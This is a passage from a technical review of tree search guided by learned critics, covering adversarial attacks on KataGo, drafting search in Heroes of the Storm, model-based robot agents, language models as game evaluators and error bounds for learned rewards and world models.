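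Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but was less effective when KataGo searched more. According to the developer's comment, the network's error here is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring.

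Cyclic groups may still be a problem in 2026. KataGo's training log has a July 2026 announcement of stronger, more efficient transformer networks and a switch to them for self-play from late August, but no results against cyclic attacks. Given Tseng and colleagues' experiment, there is little reason to expect the new design alone to solve the problem. Go Magic's interview with Wu, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, also lists circular groups among the positions that Go programs still struggle with.

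### A search that leaves its data without an adversary

Before a match of Heroes of the Storm, an online game for two teams of five, the teams take turns banning six heroes and picking ten from a pool of 90. In *Searching Beyond the Data*, Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026) used 1.94 million recorded drafts to build an MCTS program that makes these choices. Its critic estimates the chance of winning from the finished draft and predicts the winner about 57% of the time, a large edge in a balanced game. Even finished drafts need a critic because the rules don't determine which team will win the match.

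A model that imitates human players makes the opponent's choices in the search tree, so the opponent drafts like an ordinary player and doesn't look for the critic's mistakes. The search can still find those mistakes when it chooses its own heroes, because it picks the ones that lead to the highest critic scores.

Segan and colleagues called a team rare if it contained three heroes who had appeared together fewer than 25 times among the 3.73 million teams in the training data. By this measure, 63% of the search's teams were rare, compared with about 5% of human teams. The search also repeatedly produced the same combinations, and one trio, which people had fielded only 13 times, appeared in 34% of its rare teams. However, most of the rare teams were just below the threshold, and only one of the search's 17,200 teams contained a trio that never appeared in the data.

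Segan and colleagues used 260,539 later matches to test whether the critic was less accurate for rare teams. They compared the critic with a simpler model that only adds up the strengths of the individual heroes, with adjustments for the map and the players' skill level. The difference between the two predictions is the critic's estimate of how well the heroes work together. In the match results, this effect was 92% as large as estimated for rare teams and 87% for common ones, a difference well within the range of chance. They also found no significant sign of a larger error for rare teams when they used six other measures of rarity or critics trained only on older matches.

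The critic overrated the teams with the largest estimated teamwork effects. The top 10% won about 1.4 percentage points less often than predicted, whether they were rare or common. This is the optimizer's curse, and avoiding rare teams would not remove it.

Human players chose all the teams in these tests, and they may have fielded rare trios mainly when the combination made sense. The data are also consistent with the critic overrating rare teams by up to about 2 points more than common ones. Segan and colleagues therefore built simulated worlds in which they knew every possible team's true strength. They fitted a statistical model to the recorded matches and drew many versions of it that were consistent with the data. In each version, they ran the same search twice, once with the learned critic and once with the true values.

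With the true values, the search chose teams that were 1.6 percentage points more likely to win (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6), so the critic's errors caused a decision loss. In a separate test, Segan and colleagues drew new match results inside a world and trained a fresh critic on them. The search's estimate for its chosen teams was 0.6 points below their true value, with an interval from 1.8 below to 0.2 above. The search missed better teams without noticeably overrating the ones it picked. One possible reason is that training pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, so the critic underrates some very good teams.

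These results depend on the statistical model. The loss disappeared in worlds based on the same type of network as the critic. The model was also overconfident about the teams the search chose. Its 90% intervals contained the true value for only 63% to 89% of those teams, compared with 89% to 90% of human teams.

### The cost of staying near familiar teams

If a critic might be wrong about unfamiliar positions, a simple precaution is to keep the search away from them. Segan and colleagues did this by blocking any pick that created a trio seen fewer than 25 times. In most settings, this lowered the chance of winning by 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points lost to all the critic's errors.

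The block causes a large loss because it removes good teams along with overrated ones. Even a search that used the true values lost 3.0 points under it. With a threshold of 10 appearances, the loss was only 0.6 points, but most of the rare teams remained. With a threshold of 200, the loss was 6.0 points. The block at 25 would make up for its loss only if every rare team were about 4.5 points worse than the critic estimates, which is more than twice the largest overestimate consistent with the real matches.

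The policy network that guides the search had learned to build teams that the block forbids, so it had little practice in choosing among the allowed ones. When Segan and colleagues applied the block during training as well, the block weakened the program by 1.1 points instead of 2.6. With some extra search at each pick, the retrained program kept 99.7% of its teams above the threshold. It was also 0.8 points stronger than the original policy was without the block, although the interval runs from 0.5 points weaker to 2.0 points stronger.

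A softer precaution is to lower a team's score when several critics disagree about it. Segan and colleagues trained 20 critics and scored each leaf as the critics' average minus one or two standard deviations. They tested this in a version of the program that did not have to fill the usual team roles, such as healer. The share of rare teams stayed at 71% to 72%, and the chance of winning fell by about 0.2 points. The critics evidently did not disagree enough about the teams the search favoured to change its choices.

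### A critic trained for a different policy

Distribution shift can also begin during training, when search generates the critic's training data. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) studied MR.Q and TD-MPC2, two agents that control simulated robots. Both learn a critic, a policy network that chooses actions, and a model that predicts each action's effects. TD-MPC2 uses its model to search three steps ahead. It samples sequences of actions and scores each by its predicted rewards plus the critic's value for the final state. It then samples more sequences like the best ones and carries out the first action of the result. MR.Q normally acts without search.

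Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and tested TD-MPC2 without search. Search lowered MR.Q's score in 16 of 17 tasks but raised TD-MPC2's in 12 of the same 17. Prediction accuracy doesn't explain the difference. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, MR.Q's estimates of total future reward were off by about 4 and TD-MPC2's by about 41, yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points on a 1,000-point scale and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

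The explanation that Chang and colleagues propose lies in how the critic learns. For an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, training moves the critic's value towards

r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)),

where Q is the critic and π(s′) is the action that the policy network would take in s′. When the agent acts by searching, its records contain the search's actions, which often differ from the policy's. The critic then has to score the policy's action in s′ without having data on it. The policy network learns to pick actions that the critic scores highly, so it tends to pick those that the critic overrates. Since the agent follows the search instead, it rarely tries these actions and finds out what they are really worth.

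The errors also compound, because every training target contains another of the critic's estimates. If each target overrates the policy's next action by an extra δ, the critic's total overestimate settles at γδ/(1 − γ), or 99δ when γ = 0.99. Using search to choose the action in every target would remove the mismatch, but running a separate search for each of the 256 records in a typical training batch would take too much compute.

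Chang and colleagues compared the critics' estimates with the rewards that the agents earned. Adding search to MR.Q caused overestimation in nearly every task. Search helped only in the task that uses a four-legged robot called Ant, and that task had the least overestimation. This pattern is consistent with overestimation causing the poor scores, but doesn't prove it.

Search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the critic. Chang and colleagues give an example in which only one of ten actions is right at each step and a single wrong action ends all chance of a reward. Even with a perfect model and critic, 1,000 random sequences have a 63% chance of including the right one if each sequence is three steps long, but only about a one in ten million chance if each is ten steps long. Picking the action with the highest critic value at each step would succeed every time. This is one reason such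 agents search only a few steps ahead.

### Taking the lowest of several critics

To reduce the overestimation, Chang and colleagues trained ten critics and used the lowest of their ten values. They did this both in the training targets and at the leaves of the search. The resulting agent, MRS.Q, also has a few smaller changes, such as no random noise in its actions. Average scores on four groups of tasks were:

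| Agent | Gym | DM Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

In DM Control, MRS.Q still scored slightly below the agent without search. Reducing the ten critics to two lowered MRS.Q's score by 0.63 in Gym but only 0.04 in DM Control, so most of the recovery in DM Control must have come from the other changes. Using the critics' minimum only in training and their average at the leaves lowered the score by 0.33 in Gym and 0.19 in HumanoidBench with hands. The search therefore needs conservative leaf values even when training has already made the critics' estimates more conservative.

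Taking the minimum of several critics' values in effect penalizes disagreement, because the more the values differ, the further the lowest one falls below their average. The values tend to be close for actions the critics have data on and to differ for unfamiliar ones. Taking the minimum therefore lowers the scores of unfamiliar actions most, which are the ones a search guided by a single critic is likely to overrate.

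Other researchers have tried to remove the mismatch itself by training the policy network to choose the same actions as the search. Chang and colleagues tested three versions of TD-MPC2 that do this. The three versions scored between 0.54 and 0.62 in Gym, far below MRS.Q's 1.54, although one of them had the best score in DM Control. A likely problem is that the search's choices changed much faster during training than the policy network's, which made them a poor target to imitate.

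Taking the minimum of several critics' scores cannot remove an error they all share. Ten copies of KataGo's network would probably all overrate a ring of stones, since separately trained programs and even a transformer made the same mistake. As far as anyone could measure, the 20 drafting critics shared no error that large, but penalising their disagreement didn't help either. Taking the minimum is most useful when the critics' mistakes differ and overestimation is severe, as in the Gym tasks.

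### Whether search always exploits its critic

The drafting results contradict the claim that search always exploits its evaluator. The search did move far from the human data, as expected under that claim, but the critic was not measurably worse there. Nor did the search overestimate its chosen teams in the simulated worlds. It still lost 1.6 points because the critic's errors made it miss better teams. So a critic's errors can make a search choose worse positions even when the search doesn't favour positions that the critic overrates.

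For the same game, Segan and colleagues also trained a critic whose input statistics included the results of the matches it was learning to predict. This critic was overconfident, and searching with it raised the program's estimate of its chances while independent critics rated its teams lower. The same kind of search showed no such overestimation with the critic whose statistics excluded those results.

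Rare teams also consisted of heroes and pairs that the critic had learned about from many other teams, so it could estimate their strength reasonably well from those parts. In Go, a ring's safety depends on the whole loop, and what KataGo had learned from ordinary groups was misleading. KataGo's opponent also trained on many games against an unchanging network and learned to repeat whatever worked. MR.Q had no such opponent, but adding search changed its critic's training data, and the resulting overestimates entered later training targets.

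The worst-case error ε₀ is a realistic measure for a program that faces an adversary like the one that beat KataGo. KataGo's critic estimated its chance of winning at above 99% in lost positions, so its error was almost as large as possible, and the adversary could reach such positions in most games. An average over ordinary games would barely reflect this error. Tests against known attacks can also mislead. KataGo won all 50 games against the original adversary at 32 visits, then lost nearly half its games to a retrained adversary even at 4,096 visits.

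The robot agents need a different test, one that measures the critic's error on the states the agent reaches while searching. A critic's accuracy before search is added is weak evidence of its accuracy afterwards, because search changes both the training data and the agent's actions.

A worst-case assumption would have justified blocking rare teams in drafting, but the block did more harm than the errors it was meant to prevent. The average loss of 1.6 points is a more useful measure for drafting, but it applies to opponents who draft like ordinary players. Segan and colleagues have published the program's code and models, so an opponent could train against it as the adversary did against KataGo. The loss might then be larger.

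## What experiments with language-model critics in games have shown

KataGo, the drafting program and the robot agents all used critics trained for a single task. There are fewer experiments with general language models as critics, and they are harder to interpret because the model usually proposes the moves as well, so a good result could come from either role. To measure the critic's contribution, an experiment has to change only the critic, and few experiments do this.

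### Mate puzzles and small Go

In early 2024, Guo and colleagues tested their program in three settings, two of which used no critic. These were chess puzzles and games of Go on a 5×5 board, which are short enough for every simulation to reach a real outcome. In both, the language model only limited the search to the moves it proposed.

Guo and colleagues used puzzles from the chess site Lichess that required checkmate in a given number of moves. For each length from three to eight moves, they took the 100 puzzles with the highest difficulty ratings. A line of play scored 1 if it gave checkmate in time and −1 otherwise. They used GPT-3.5 as the language model, which costs less than GPT-4. When GPT-3.5 played alone, it gave 20 answers and the program chose the most common legal one.

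| Moves to mate | GPT-3.5 as pruner, 50 simulations | MCTS, 10,000 simulations | MCTS, 50 simulations | GPT-3.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 33% | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 67% | 10% | 1% | 15% |
| 5 | 19% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| 6 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 7 | 37% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 8 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At every puzzle length, 50 simulations on the proposed moves solved more puzzles than 10,000 simulations on all legal moves. Keeping three moves per position cuts the 52.5 million lines of a typical mate in three to 243. Even then, a mate in eight has about 14 million lines. Fifty simulations can find such a mate only if the model proposes very few moves or constant checks leave the opponent few legal replies.

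The program solved more of the eight-move puzzles than of the five-move ones, and Guo and colleagues don't explain why. The way the puzzles were selected may be responsible. Long mates are rarer, so the 100 hardest come from a smaller pool and may be easier relative to their length. Many long mates are also series of checks, which are easier to follow than a quiet move with many replies.

In the Go experiment, each program played Black in 20 games against an ordinary MCTS program with 1,000 simulations. The score was Black's territory minus White's. The language model alone lost by 8.0 points on average, and MCTS alone won by 1.3 points with 50 simulations and by 9.5 with 10,000. With the language model as pruner, MCTS won by 11.9 points with 50 simulations. That margin is only 2.4 points larger than the one for MCTS alone with 10,000 simulations, a difference that could be chance in 20 games.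 Black also has the advantage of moving first, so a program could win without being stronger than its opponent.

These two experiments show that a weak language model can be useful for pruning. They provide no evidence about critic error, because the search used only exact results.

### Full chess with GPT-4 in the critic

In full chess, the program played White against low levels of Stockfish. It searched to a depth of ten with 50 simulations per move, and GPT-4 proposed the moves. At each leaf, the program added a piece count to GPT-4's positional score, both in centipawns, and divided the sum by 1,000, so an extra queen was worth 0.9. A win was worth 10 and a draw 0.

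The table gives average results, with a win as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Stockfish level | GPT-4 alone | Full program | MCTS, 100,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0 |

By the usual rating formula, the full program was about 330 to 490 points stronger than GPT-4 alone. Guo and colleagues don't give the number of games, so these figures could be imprecise. The opponents were weak by engine standards. In Schultz and colleagues' later tests, Stockfish was rated 1320 at level 0, 2203 at level 5 and 3474 at level 20. If the levels mean the same in both papers, the full program was about as strong as a club player.

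The result does not show whether GPT-4's scores helped, hurt or made no difference. The last column covers two versions of MCTS, one that played every simulation to the end of the game and one that stopped at depth ten and used the piece count. Neither won or drew a game, but both searched all legal moves. The full program differs from the piece-count version in both the pruner and GPT-4's scores, and the puzzles had already shown that a pruner can make a large difference without any critic. No test used the pruner and the piece count without GPT-4's scores, which would have separated the two effects.

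The piece-count version was also easy to beat. With about 35 legal moves per position, 100,000 simulations visit each sequence of three plies only about twice. Most of the remaining 17 plies are nearly arbitrary, so the piece count measures the material left after many poor moves. A shallow minimax search with the same piece count would have been a better comparison.

The experiment also doesn't test whether the critic's error shrinks by a factor of γᴴ. The search used a single depth, and Guo and colleagues don't state the discount factor. Measuring the effect would require running the same critic at several depths with a known discount.

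If there was little or no discounting, the scale of the scores makes the theorem's guarantee very weak. At γ = 1, a won position has a true value of 10, but if White's only advantage is an extra queen, the piece count gives 0.9. GPT-4's positional score would have to add the other 9.1, the equivalent of about ten queens. The worst-case error ε₀ is therefore close to the full value of a win.

Because a win has such a high value, an unfinished position will almost never score as high as a checkmate. The critic's errors are therefore unlikely to hide a forced mate that the search has found, but an optimistic critic can still hide a draw by scoring an unfinished position above it.

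### A transformer trained as a chess critic

Schultz and colleagues used a specialised transformer with 2.7 billion parameters instead of a general language model. Given a position and a move as text, it outputs the new position, the legal moves, winning chances for some or all of them, and a best move. The program can request fewer winning chances to save computing time. They trained the model to name a best move separately because many moves in a won position have a winning chance near 100%, and a program that picks freely among them may never deliver checkmate.

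In what Schultz and colleagues call external search, an ordinary MCTS program uses this network in place of both a critic and a game engine. Each simulation reaches a new position and calls the network once. The predicted winning chances guide the search towards promising moves, but every legal move keeps a small probability. The new position's value is the highest winning chance among its moves. If the network returns text in the wrong format, the program gives that position a value of minus infinity and avoids it from then on.

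Taking the highest of many predictions can overrate a leaf, as in the optimizer's curse, but Schultz and colleagues don't measure this bias.

The tournaments used different numbers of simulations. Ratings are comparable only within a column. A dash marks a setting without a published result.

| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1367 | 1278 | 98 | 713 |
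| 100 | 1435 | 1377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 1542 | 1432 | 428 | 1002 |
| 500 | 1592 | 1506 | 445 | 1048 |
| 1,000 | 1633 | 1561 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 1707 | 1602 | – | – |

Chess960 is chess with a shuffled starting position, and Hex is a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. In chess, 100 simulations add 68 points, which gives an expected score of about 60% against the network without search. With 2,000 simulations, the gain is 340 points and the expected score is about 88%. Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling of the number of simulations adds about 63 points on average.

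Schultz and colleagues estimate that their program's rating, on the scale that chess engines use, is 2923 without search and 3209 with 2,000 simulations. They warn that the ratings with search are not accurate, because the scale comes from fast games and their program is too slow to play at that speed.

The gains in Connect Four and Hex also include the effect of a change to the critic. Without search, those programs ranked moves by the most likely band of winning chances, while the programs with search used the average over all bands. In chess, that change alone added 50 points without search. Schultz and colleagues compared the two methods within MCTS, and the average did noticeably better in every case. This comparison comes close to isolating the critic, because the network stays the same and only the method of scoring moves from its predictions changes. But the scores also guide which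 moves the search explores, so some of the improvement may come from better exploration.

The tournaments show that search without discounting makes a strong trained critic considerably more useful. They don't show how much of the critic's error remains at the root. A program can improve because deeper lines reach finished games, because they play out exchanges of pieces, or because errors partly cancel in the averages.

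In internal search, the network writes out the whole search as text in a single call. Schultz and colleagues built minimax trees up to three levels deep, using Stockfish's evaluations of the positions, and turned each tree into a line of text. They then trained the network further on a mixture of 40% search trees and 60% of its original data. The prompt sets the depth and the number of moves to consider. The network then writes the tree, passes the values back to the starting position and names a move.

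The tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions, and playing strength rose with the length of the text. In one example, the network first rated a non-winning move highest, then found the only winning move by looking one step further. These tests searched at most two levels deep and four moves per position. Schultz and colleagues stopped each game once one side was 1,200 centipawns ahead, because the search training did not teach the network the quickest way to finish a won game.

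### Prompted scores in Pokémon battles

In a competitive Pokémon battle, each player has a team of six creatures with one active at a time, and on each turn a player attacks or switches to another creature. Parts of the opponent's team stay hidden until play reveals them. *PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025) plays these battles using minimax search, with a language model that proposes moves, predicts the opponent's replies and scores the leaves. A separate calculator estimates how much damage each attack does.

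Under the scoring prompt, effective moves, surviving creatures and the chance of winning raise a position's score, while a slower active creature, a strong opposing team and too much switching lower it. The minimax backup then works as in chess, with the model's scores in place of final results.

| Program | Language model | Wins against the rule-based program Abyssal |
|---|---|---|
| PokéChamp | GPT-4o | 84% |
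| PokéChamp | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 56% |
| Damage calculator with one step of lookahead | None | 44% |
| PokéLLMon, an earlier program without tree search | GPT-4o | 40% |

Each pair of programs played at least 25 games. If the 84% comes from 25 games, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 94%. PokéChamp with GPT-4o also won 76% of its games against PokéLLMon.

Karten and colleagues did not test the program with another critic replacing the model's scores. Switching from Llama to GPT-4o changed the model in all three roles at once, so the 28-point gain could have come from better proposals, better predictions of the opponent or better scores. The calculator's 44% shows that some of the playing strength needs no language model.

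Calling a language model many times per turn is also slow. In 50 games against people online, PokéChamp lost about a third by running out of time and won 76% of the rest. A faster version could skip the search and use the calculator's move. It was rated between 1150 and 1310, while the original was rated above 1300. But Karten and colleagues tested the faster version six months later, when players' strategies had changed, so the difference in ratings doesn't measure the value of search.

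One of the two strategies that gave PokéChamp trouble was a defensive team that wins slowly through healing and small repeated damage. Against it, PokéChamp switched creatures too often, even though its scoring prompt penalises switching. Karten and colleagues suggest that the search was too short to reach the long-term damage and that the critic may have underweighted that damage. Underweighting it would be a systematic error, because positions where long-term damage matters recur throughout a game against a defensive team.

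It also did badly against opponents who kept switching. In one game it repeatedly chose the same type of attack while the opponent alternated between two creatures that resisted it. At live demonstrations, people who knew they were playing the program found and exploited this weakness. Poor prediction of the opponent is one likely cause, so it is not clear that the critic was at fault.

### Evaluators that a language model writes as code

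A language model can also write the critic as a short program, which the search can then use to score thousands of leaves without calling the model again. The program gives the same position the same score every time, and a programmer can read its code. But a mistake in the code affects every position with the relevant feature, so the program's errors are likely to be systematic.

*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used this method for the hidden-role game Avalon and for GOPS, a card game in which two players bid for prizes at the same time. One simple evaluator for GOPS adds the cards left in a player's hand to the points already won. To improve an evaluator's code, the system plays games against itself with MCTS and finds the positions where the search's estimate differs most from the evaluator's score. It describes these positions to the language model in words, asks for an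 idea and has the model write the idea into the code. Later versions build on the evaluators that win more games.

The improvement process mattered more than the initial code. Light and colleagues compared five ways of revising evaluators with GPT-3.5, each producing 40 versions for GOPS. Their method finished 1.5 points ahead of its opponents on average, with a spread of 0.99, while the next best listed average was 0.09 points ahead. When they replaced self-play games with a language model's criticism of the evaluator, the resulting evaluators finished 0.27 points behind on average, compared with 0.87 ahead for self-play, but both results varied widely.

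Next, Light and colleagues tested the original evaluator and versions improved over 20 and 40 rounds, each with different amounts of search. The improved evaluators gained more from each increase in search. If more search were making the evaluators' errors unimportant, the original should have caught up instead. A large enough search would reach the end of every game and make the evaluator irrelevant, but the budgets in this experiment were evidently too small for that.

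The improved evaluators also beat two neural-network methods that learned from the same number of games, which was 320 in GOPS. Networks usually need far more data, and both methods improved when Light and colleagues gave them more, so the comparison is evidence for written evaluators mainly when games are scarce.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the rules of a game as code from a description and five recorded games. The model also wrote several evaluators. The recorded games don't include the true value of each position, so the researchers couldn't check the evaluators against known values and used a tournament to select the best one. The program then ran 1,000 simulations per move. The study tested ten games, including four invented for it. In nine of the ten, the program matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing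 moves directly.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the critic alone by comparing the written evaluator with the average result of ten random playouts from each new leaf, leaving the rest of the search unchanged. The evaluator clearly helped in Bargaining, a negotiation game, when the program was the second player. They also used an evaluator in an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. In the other games, they saw no improvement or deterioration. They write in the introduction that evaluators significantly improve the search, which is too broad a description of these results.

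A likely reason is that random playouts were already good enough in many of these games. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, 1,000 simulations can examine most of the important lines of play. In Bargaining, random players accept bad deals and reject good ones, so playouts give a poor estimate of what a sensible opponent would do. How much an evaluator matters can therefore depend on the game, even with the same search and the same language model.

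### Whether models use the deep lines they write

Many language models now write a long reasoning trace before answering, and in a game the trace often contains lines of play several moves deep. The model is then both the search program and the critic. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these deep lines affect the move the model chooses.

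Chen and colleagues used a game in which two players place pieces on a 4×9 board and try to get four in a row. In a tournament of 27 models, 14 provided complete traces, for a total of 9,696. GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves mentioned in it, and the researchers checked a sample of the trees by hand.

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. The number of first moves they considered accounted for this advantage, and depth added no explanatory power once that number was controlled for. The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 plies. Earlier researchers estimated 4 to 6 plies for people playing the same game, but they inferred depth from the people's moves, so the two ranges are not directly comparable.

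Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each model's move from its tree. They scored positions with a formula that counts both unfinished rows and pieces near the centre. One prediction used minimax to back up the scores of the deepest positions. The other used only the score of the position right after each candidate move. This shallow prediction was more accurate for all 13 models with enough data. On the turns where only one prediction was right, it was the shallow one 1,236 times and the minimax one 512 times.

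This comparison depends on the scoring formula. If a model judges distant positions by something other than centre control and unfinished rows, the minimax prediction could fail even though the model uses its deep lines. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the traces of three models and asked each model to choose again.

| Change to the trace | How often the move changed in the three models |
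|---|---|
| Remove the final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Also remove everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% |
| Instead remove the longest discussion of another move | 1.2%, 0.0% and 0.4% |
| Put back only the shallow paragraphs about the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5% |
| Put back deeper paragraphs as well | 3.7%, 2.1% and 2.4% |

The trace therefore affects the choice, but almost all of the effect comes from the shallow paragraphs. Deeper analysis could still influence the choice indirectly, because a short paragraph about a move may already contain the conclusion of that analysis, for example that the move loses. The study also covers only one game and excludes models whose developers publish only summaries of their reasoning.

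In MCTS or minimax, the code always carries a leaf's score back towards the root. A language model searching in its own text may instead evaluate a distant position and then choose a move without using that evaluation. When this happens, the evaluation has little effect on the move, whether it is right or wrong.

Schultz and colleagues trained their internal-search network to pass values back through the tree, so it may well use the deeper lines. The network plays better when it writes more, but that is not enough to show that it uses them, since the models in the four-in-a-row tournament also won more with larger trees. A more direct test would be to remove the deep part of the network's text and check whether its move changes.

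### How accurately language models score positions

There seem to be no published measurements from 2026 of how far general language models' chess scores are from an engine's. The most relevant figures are still from December 2025, when Hu and colleagues reported average gaps of 330 to 736 centipawns. Guo and colleagues' program adds the model's score to a piece count, so an error of even 330 centipawns would be enough to cancel an extra bishop. GPT-4's actual error in that program is unknown, because Hu and colleagues did not test GPT-4 and the program's prompt asked only for positional factors.

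Newer chess tests often evaluate a model's moves instead of the scores it gives positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses three sets of 500 positions that differ in how familiar they should be to a model. The least familiar set has both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The paper measures centipawn loss, which is how much worse the model's move is than the engine's best move. This estimates decision loss rather than a critic's accuracy.

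The position test by Wen and colleagues requires scores, but only rough ones. The model chooses from −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 centipawns, and every position has an engine score within 50 centipawns of one of these values. Under the conversion that Schultz and colleagues use, 200 centipawns corresponds to a 68% chance of winning and 400 to an 81% chance. A model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to rank two leaves whose winning chances differ by five percentage points.

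The test also excludes positions where the engine has found a forced mate. Missing one is among the largest errors a chess critic can make, so a high score would not show that a model is safe to use at the leaves of a search.

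## Planning when the rules or the final score are also learned

Chess and Go programs can rely on exact rules for moves and results, but a program that shops on a website or writes a research plan often can't. It may have to predict what a click will do and may have no sure way to tell whether the finished plan is good. Some systems also use a language model for these jobs. The planner in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) uses a language model to propose actions, simulate their results and estimate the value of the states it reaches. Errors can then enter at every simulated step, as well as in the value estimate at the leaf.

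### Errors in the reward for each step

Suppose an agent knows exactly what its actions do, but a model estimates the reward for each step and can be wrong by up to r. If the search's values are wrong by at most e at one level of the tree, they are wrong by at most r + γe one step closer to the root. Starting from a critic error of ε₀ at the leaves, H steps give a root value error of at most

r(1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹) + γᴴε₀ = R + γᴴ(ε₀ − R), where R = r/(1 − γ).

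R is the discounted total of an error of r on every step forever. Searching deeper lowers the limit only if ε₀ is larger than R, and it never brings the limit below R. With γ = 0.95 and r = 0.02, R is 0.4:

| Search depth in steps | Limit if ε₀ = 0.5 | Limit if ε₀ = 0.4 | Limit if ε₀ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

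In the last column, the critic is more accurate than the reward model, so a deeper search replaces the critic's estimate of future reward with a sum of the reward model's less accurate estimates.

The middle column can arise when the critic has learned from the same reward model that the search uses. A perfectly trained critic would then give each state its exact value under the learned rewards, which can differ from the true value by as much as R. Because the critic's values are already consistent with the rewards that the search adds up, the search would return the same wrong value at every depth, and comparing shallow and deep searches would not reveal the error.

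Without discounting, the limit is ε₀ + Hr, which grows with every step. If each step of a 40-step plan is misjudged by 0.02, the step errors can add up to 0.8. Independent random errors would partly cancel, but a reward model that always overrates the same kind of step would come close to the limit.

The floor also applies to decision loss. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) bounds this loss for agents that learn rewards, transitions and a critic. The bound includes the term 2r/(1 − γ), or 2R, at every search depth. The critic's term shrinks with depth as before, and the bound again holds only for an agent that carries out each plan in full.

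### A model that judges only the finished result

In many tasks, the only reward comes at the end, when a language model scores the finished answer or plan. If that score can be wrong by up to j and there is no discount, the root value can also be wrong by up to j, even when the search follows every line to its end.

Trying more solutions doesn't remove the error either. Suppose 10% of the proposed solutions to a problem are right, and the judge accepts 95% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it accepts 95 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so an accepted solution has a 68% chance of being right. Proposing more solutions makes it more likely that at least one is accepted, but doesn't change that 68%. On a harder problem, where only 1% of the proposed solutions are right, the same judge accepts about five wrong solutions for each right one, and the chance drops to 16%.

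Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured how much accuracy is lost when such a judge picks the final answer. They tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 23 sets of maths problems and used a process reward model, a critic trained to score each step of a solution, as the judge. When the language model wrote eight solutions per problem, at least one was right 79.8% of the time. The reward model's top-scoring solution was right 72.7% of the time, only slightly more than the 71.4% from a majority vote. The seven-point gap between 79.8% and 72.7% comes from choosing among finished solutions, so a deeper search would not remove it.

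Tree search did not improve on this choice. MCTS reached 71.2%, and beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step, reached 71.9%. Both generated far more text. A search that always extended the partial solution with the highest score reached only 46.0%. The reward model's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This version of MCTS used only the scores of finished solutions, which may be why it did much better than the search that followed intermediate scores.

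### Errors in predicting what an action does

If a model also predicts the result of each action, the search may score a future that will never happen. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) treats a plan as a series of steps, each of which may contain an invented state or an impossible action. If each step has a 2% chance of such an error and the steps are independent, a 20-step plan has a 33% chance of containing at least one, and a 50-step plan has a 64% chance.

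The lookahead bound of Sikchi and colleagues, in its general form, includes these errors. An agent that carries out each plan in full loses at most

2/(1 − γᴴ) · [ m·(r_max·Σ tγᵗ + Hγᴴ·V_max) + p/2 + γᴴε₀ ],

where the sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1. Here m is the largest amount by which the model's probability for any set of next states can be wrong, and p is the value lost because the search misses the best plan in its own model. The largest reward for one step is r_max, and the largest value the critic can give is V_max. The factor t appears because the chance that the simulation has parted from reality after t steps is at most tm.

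The bound can have a best depth. With γ = 0.95, r_max = V_max = 1, ε₀ = 0.3 and p = 0, it gives:

| Search depth in steps | Limit if m = 0.001 | Limit if m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 1.34 | 2.79 |
| 31 | 0.61 | 4.74 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 7.38 |

The limit is lowest at 31 steps for the more accurate model and at 8 steps for the less accurate one, because shallower searches rely too much on the critic and deeper ones too much on the simulation.

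This turning point depends on how the bound treats rewards, however. The formula allows a reward of 1 at every step, although the critic never gives a value above 1. If V_max is instead r_max/(1 − γ), the most that an agent could ever collect, the terms containing m add up to

2mγ·r_max/(1 − γ)²

at every depth. The limit then keeps falling as the search gets deeper. A constant prediction error per step is therefore not enough to guarantee a best finite depth.

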